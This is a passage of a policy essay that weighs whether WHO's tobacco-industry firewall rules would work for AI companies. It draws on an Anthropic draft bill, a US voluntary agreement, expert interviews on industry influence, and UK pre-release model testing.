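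A practical defence of the agreement is that without it there might have been nothing. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse, so refusing the agreement would not have produced a law that autumn. But Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. It is too early to say whether the agreement will delay regulation, as the cigarette makers' voluntary agreements did, but Trump promised on the day he signed it that the government would not limit the development of AI.

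### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test the models. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

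Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill, and some were "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Hashim thinks the company's business interests outweighed its concern for safety.

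Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" and said the company had been advocating them to federal and state lawmakers since June. Anthropic conceded that the wording that would override some state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the passage, according to Stanciuc.

The guidelines cover legislatures as well as ministries, so Recommendation 3.4, applied to AI, would require members of Congress to turn down any bill drafted by an AI company, even a strict one from Anthropic. Hashim describes Anthropic's long-standing theory that leading in AI gets it into policy discussions in Washington, where it can press for adequate regulation. A firewall would shut every AI company out of those discussions, including any that sincerely wanted tougher rules.

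However, the recommendation restricts the source of a text and does little about its content. Politico reported that the draft's language mirrors California's AI laws, so a congressional office could copy similar wording from a state statute without opening Anthropic's document. The rule also applies to officials, not companies, so Anthropic could keep promoting its ideas in public. Lawmakers could question it about them at an open hearing if they needed the information to regulate.

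The tobacco guidelines restrict whom a government may hire for policy work, but they do not mention auditors whom the companies choose and pay. Both American cases, the White House commitment and Anthropic's bill, rely on such auditors. A version of the guidelines for AI would need a new recommendation about them.

### Sorting the recommendations

Someone would have to define the AI industry before any of the rules could apply to it. The Convention defines tobacco companies by what they make, import or distribute, but many kinds of business now build or sell AI. Abdalla and Abdalla chose their list of large technology companies by discussion and a vote, and it included Uber and Samsung but not Oracle.

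Several recommendations, mainly those on transparency, gifts and jobs, would then work for AI with little more than a change in the industry's name. Others depend on government having no use for the product, as is the case with cigarettes. But governments do use AI. On the day of the White House signing, for example, the US government launched a chatbot to help people find public services. Officials who buy or run such systems have to talk to their suppliers, but recommendation 2.1, read literally, allows contact only for regulation.

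If applied word for word to AI, Recommendation 6.3, which limits how companies publicise their good works, might also stop a company from publishing safety research that outside scientists and regulators would want to read.

The remaining recommendations are clear enough, but applied to AI they would forbid things governments now do deliberately. WHO tells governments without a state-owned tobacco company not to invest in the industry, and tells all governments not to give it incentives or special tax exemptions. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, whose products include AI chips, and many American states exempt data centres from sales tax.

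| Recommendation | What it would mean for AI | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Hold necessary meetings in public or publish records of them | Unchanged |
| 4.4, 4.5, 4.6 | Officials report job moves to and from AI companies and sell their shares | Unchanged |
| 4.10, 4.11 | Officials take no gifts; governments ban political donations or require their disclosure | Unchanged |
| 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 | Companies report their lobbying, register their lobbyists and face penalties for false information | Unchanged |
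| 1.1 | Warn the public about specific risks of AI instead of an "addictive and harmful" product | Needs rewording |
| 2.1 | Limit contact to regulation, with an exception for buying and running AI systems | Needs rewording |
| 4.8, 4.9 | Keep industry employees off advisory groups and delegations, once the rule says which companies and meetings it covers | Needs rewording |
| 6.2, 6.3 | Restrict companies' publicity about good works but not their safety research | Needs rewording |
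| 3.1 | No voluntary agreements, such as the White House commitment | Bars current practice |
| 3.4 | No company-drafted bills and no joint drafting of codes | Bars current practice |
| 4.7, 7.2 | No public investment in AI companies | Bars current practice |
| 7.1, 7.3 | No subsidies or special tax exemptions, including those for data centres | Bars current practice |

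## Whether the reasons for the rule hold for AI companies

The case for a firewall around tobacco policy rests on four claims:

1. The industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with the aim of the policy.
2. The industry distorts policy when it helps to make it.
3. Regulators can do without the industry's help.
4. Officials can tell who belongs to the industry.

All four reasons are fairly easy to defend for cigarettes, but each is harder to defend for AI, especially the claim that regulators can manage without the companies.

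### Conflicting interests

Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, so a tobacco company can hardly grow without adding to the harm that a health ministry is trying to prevent. AI companies are in a different position. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expect large benefits in medicine, farming and education as well as harms that could be severe and irreversible. Some AI companies also ask for regulation, as Anthropic did with its draft bill.

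However, a narrower conflict is enough to justify limits on contact. A developer that would have to hold back a profitable model for months of tests has a reason to want weaker tests, however much good the model might do. A company that asks for regulation can have this conflict too. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* One expert suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force their competitors to catch up. Another thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first.

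The narrower conflict supports the recommendations on meetings (heading 2), on officials' jobs, shares and gifts (heading 4) and on company reporting (heading 5). Shunning a company's charitable projects (heading 6) and refusing it any tax break (heading 7) require the stronger claim, because these measures make sense if the public would be better off with a smaller industry. Few governments believe that about AI. A government could reasonably subsidise software that detects tumours while strictly regulating the company that makes it.

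### Whether the companies distort policy

There are no archives on AI companies like those on tobacco, so much of the evidence about them is expert opinion. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They showed the experts a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table gives the six most common answers and what the tobacco guidelines would do about each.

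| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Effect of the tobacco guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 | Limited in private meetings, untouched in public debate |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 | Restricted directly (2.1, 2.2) |
| Academic capture, for example through research funding | 10 | Mostly untouched |
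| Information management: withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 | Reduced by compulsory reports and penalties (5.2, 5.4) |
| Status: officials' deference to famous executives and engineers | 7 | Reduced only if officials meet them less |
| Media capture, for example through sponsored articles | 7 | Mostly untouched |

These numbers show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Showing the experts a list may also have prompted some of their answers. Most did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many worried about the companies' influence. They mainly feared that it would lead to weak rules or none.

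If the experts are right, a firewall between officials and AI companies would fail to block much of the industry's influence. A company can set the agenda by publishing its own safety policy or hosting a conference, and an official who never meets its lobbyists will still hear its message.

Studies that try to measure influence give mixed results. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how public comments affect American regulations of all kinds. Some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on the final rules, while others found at best a weak link between what commenters wanted and what the rules contained. In one study of 854 rules, about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they made no change to the binding text.

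This evidence is enough to justify recording contacts and being wary of company drafts, since an official may not notice what a draft leaves out. It gives weaker support for refusing most meetings. Wei and colleagues themselves consider some industry participation desirable because it gives regulators technical expertise.

### What regulators need from the companies

Independent researchers could study smokers without the tobacco companies' permission, and by the 1950s they had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. But nobody outside an AI company can study an unreleased model unless the company allows it. Bommasani and colleagues say the leading developers have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks.

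A badly informed rule can also do more harm in AI than in tobacco. If a health ministry makes cigarettes too hard to sell, few people's health will suffer, but an AI regulator that sets the wrong test could keep a useful medical product off the market. To avoid this, the regulator needs facts about the models, access to test them and people who understand them. Companies have all three, but a government can get each in a different way without relying on the companies' goodwill.

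#### Facts about unreleased models

Governments can get many of the facts by requiring companies to disclose them. Drug companies must give regulators their trial results before they can sell a medicine. A law could likewise make AI developers report their test results, known risks and safety incidents before release. This would extend the company reports in recommendation 5.2. If officials did not understand a result, a written question to the developer would count as strictly necessary contact.

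Officials have to know what to ask a company for, and the company can avoid finding things out. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes allegations by four Meta employees that the company hid research on risks to children. The employees also said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including about children using virtual-reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

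Most of Bak-Coleman and colleagues' examples come from social media, so they are only indirect evidence about AI developers. One exception involves Google, which by their account fired the researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract a paper on problems with large language models.

Voluntary data sharing does not solve the problem either. Meta agreed to share Facebook data with academics through a project called Social Science One, but the researchers waited almost two years for it. Several papers had come out before they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate, but the researchers had no other data to check Meta's against.

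As a remedy, they propose requiring companies to share data with independent researchers and perhaps to publish internal research after a set period. They admit that a duty to publish might discourage companies from doing the research. They also reject an "absolute firewall" between companies and universities, because working with a company can give academics data they could not otherwise get.

#### Who supplies the published evidence

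Regulators depend much less on the companies for published evidence. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments that organisations and individuals sent to American federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared comments of equal length.

Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of that length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more laws and government documents than businesses did, but not significantly more research.

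Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more often than others did, as an earlier study of the food industry had found, but they found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight organisations, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, made 55% of the self-citations.

An agency that ignored business comments would therefore lose relatively few references to published research. But it might also lose developers' descriptions of unpublished tests, which may be what the agency most needs to hear about. Tran and colleagues could not count these because there is no source to cite. They also could not measure whether any of the evidence changed a regulator's mind, and their business category includes companies of every kind, not just AI developers.

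#### Access for testing

Access to unreleased models is harder to get without the companies' cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in November 2023, tests new models before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that this testing has found dozens of vulnerabilities. But the institute depends on developers' goodwill, because no law lets it demand access to a model.

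In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Kelly described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, 2026). *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration then dropped its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute regained access after 17 days.

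The tobacco guidelines, applied literally, would probably end this testing. The institute is a research body and doesn't regulate anyone, so its contact with developers is not strictly necessary for regulation (2.1), and the testing is a voluntary arrangement (3.1). If Britain adopted these rules and changed nothing else, it would lose safety information it has no other way of getting.

Parliament could avoid this by requiring developers to submit their models for testing before selling them in Britain. Conversations between the testers and a company's engineers would then be strictly necessary contact. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of legal powers to access models. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose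 model to evaluate it. However, the Act regulates models that companies put on the EU market, so this power may be less useful before release.

Even with a British law, American developers could release their models late in Britain or not at all, and the White House could still object. A reluctant company might also do only what the law required. Good testing may need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and an engineer who can explain strange results. A government can require by law that companies provide that version, but it is hard to compel an engineer to be helpful.

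Relying on goodwill is risky because an institute that needs the companies' permission has a reason not to annoy them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri do not suggest that the British institute has softened its findings, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had. Legal powers would reduce that worry even if the companies kept cooperating willingly.

#### Skilled people

Governments can hire experts instead of borrowing them from companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute has recruited strong technical staff although it pays less than the private sector. The tobacco guidelines would allow such hiring. A recruit from an AI company would declare the old job (4.5), sell any shares in the industry (4.6) and give notice of any plan to return (4.4). Selling the shares could be an obstacle for someone whose savings are in a privately held company.

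Wei and colleagues warn that the government has to balance limits on job moves against its need for people who know the technology. They suggest better pay and working conditions for regulators. One of their interviewees thought there were few credible leaders in AI policy who were independent of the industry and would not look for a job in it after leaving government.

A firewall would, however, stop governments from using experts paid by the companies. Wei and colleagues report that industry money has funded some technical staff working for the US Congress. One interviewee said that technical expertise sometimes makes a congressional office less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This could be because the staff understand the technology or because of who pays them. If Congress paid for its own experts, it would get their knowledge without having to wonder whether industry money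 had influenced their advice.

### Who counts as the industry

Wei and colleagues' interviewees named eight kinds of business that try to influence AI policy, including developers, chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers and venture capital firms. These businesses sometimes want opposing things. The list also includes any company that deploys AI in its products or services, so a rule that treated them all as one industry would cover much of the economy.

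Defining the industry separately for each policy would be more practical. Nvidia has an obvious stake in limits on chip exports and a more distant one in how chatbots talk to children. Cloud companies are often an easy case, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models. Bommasani and colleagues give similar advice about which companies a regulation should cover. They say the thresholds, such as the computing power used to train a model or its number of users, should follow from the policy's goal and change as the technology does.

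Academics with company funding are harder to classify, partly because officials may not know who they are. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people whom Meta said it had funded or given fellowships, but found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged money from the company. This is a rough comparison because it compares people with papers, but they also found academics who had failed to declare such ties. Recommendation 4.8 covers the industry's employees and would not automatically exclude a professor with a Meta grant. Excluding everyone with such a grant could deprive a government of many of its best advisers, so disclosure and recusal may suit these academics better.

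Governments that buy or build AI have interests of their own. The tobacco guidelines offer a precedent here because they also apply to state-owned tobacco companies. A government could separate the office that regulates an AI system from the one that buys or builds it, and record communications between the two.

The same problem could arise at the British institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help British firms that test AI systems win contracts, in a market that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. An institute with that task might be slower to report that one of those firms does poor testing.

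### Rights to speak and to petition

Even a well-defined firewall must be consistent with constitutional rights. In the United States, companies can rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the right to petition the government. Wei and colleagues note that measures against lobbying and donations may face legal barriers.

These rights are less of an obstacle than they first appear, because most of the tobacco recommendations govern how officials behave and leave companies free to speak. In *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), the US Supreme Court upheld a law under which public colleges held certain policy discussions only with a union's representatives. The Court said that the rights to speak and petition do not oblige policymakers to listen. A senator could therefore refuse to meet AI companies, or could return their draft bills unread. A law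 requiring every official to do the same would be easier to challenge, especially if it seemed to punish the companies for their opinions.

American agencies have less freedom than senators to exclude AI companies. Tran and colleagues explain that agencies making rules generally have to invite written comments from anyone and consider them. An agency could not exclude AI companies from this process unless Congress changed the law. But most agencies publish the comments, so this kind of contact already fits recommendation 2.2.

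Recommendation 6.3, on publicity about good works, would probably fail in an American court, because it directly restricts companies' speech. A full ban on political spending would fail too. Federal law already prohibits companies from giving money to candidates for federal office, but since *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) they have been free to spend as much as they like on their own political advertising.

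### A milder lesson from tobacco

Bommasani and colleagues also draw on the history of tobacco, but they do not conclude that governments should keep AI companies at a distance. They argue that governments should make the companies disclose what they know about risks and have independent experts check it. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of harm after a model's release. They say they are not equating the motives of AI companies with those of tobacco companies.

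This approach lets officials use the companies' expertise without relying on their word. But it does little about lobbying, which is a large part of Bommasani and colleagues' account. In 1964 the US Surgeon General publicly linked smoking to lung cancer. Two years later the first federal rule required only a line on each pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line and opposed stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. Disclosing their internal research might have strengthened the case for a tougher label, but the main danger was already public when they won the weaker one.

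Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, concludes from the risk of capture that lawmakers should instead write fewer laws about particular technologies and let courts apply general law on fraud, injury and contracts. He argues that regulators who lack expertise turn to the industry for guidance, and that large technology companies end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. His approach would give lobbyists fewer rules to influence, but courts usually act only after someone has been harmed. The American states won a settlement from the cigarette makers worth at least $200 billion over its first 25 years, but not until 1998, 34 years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking.
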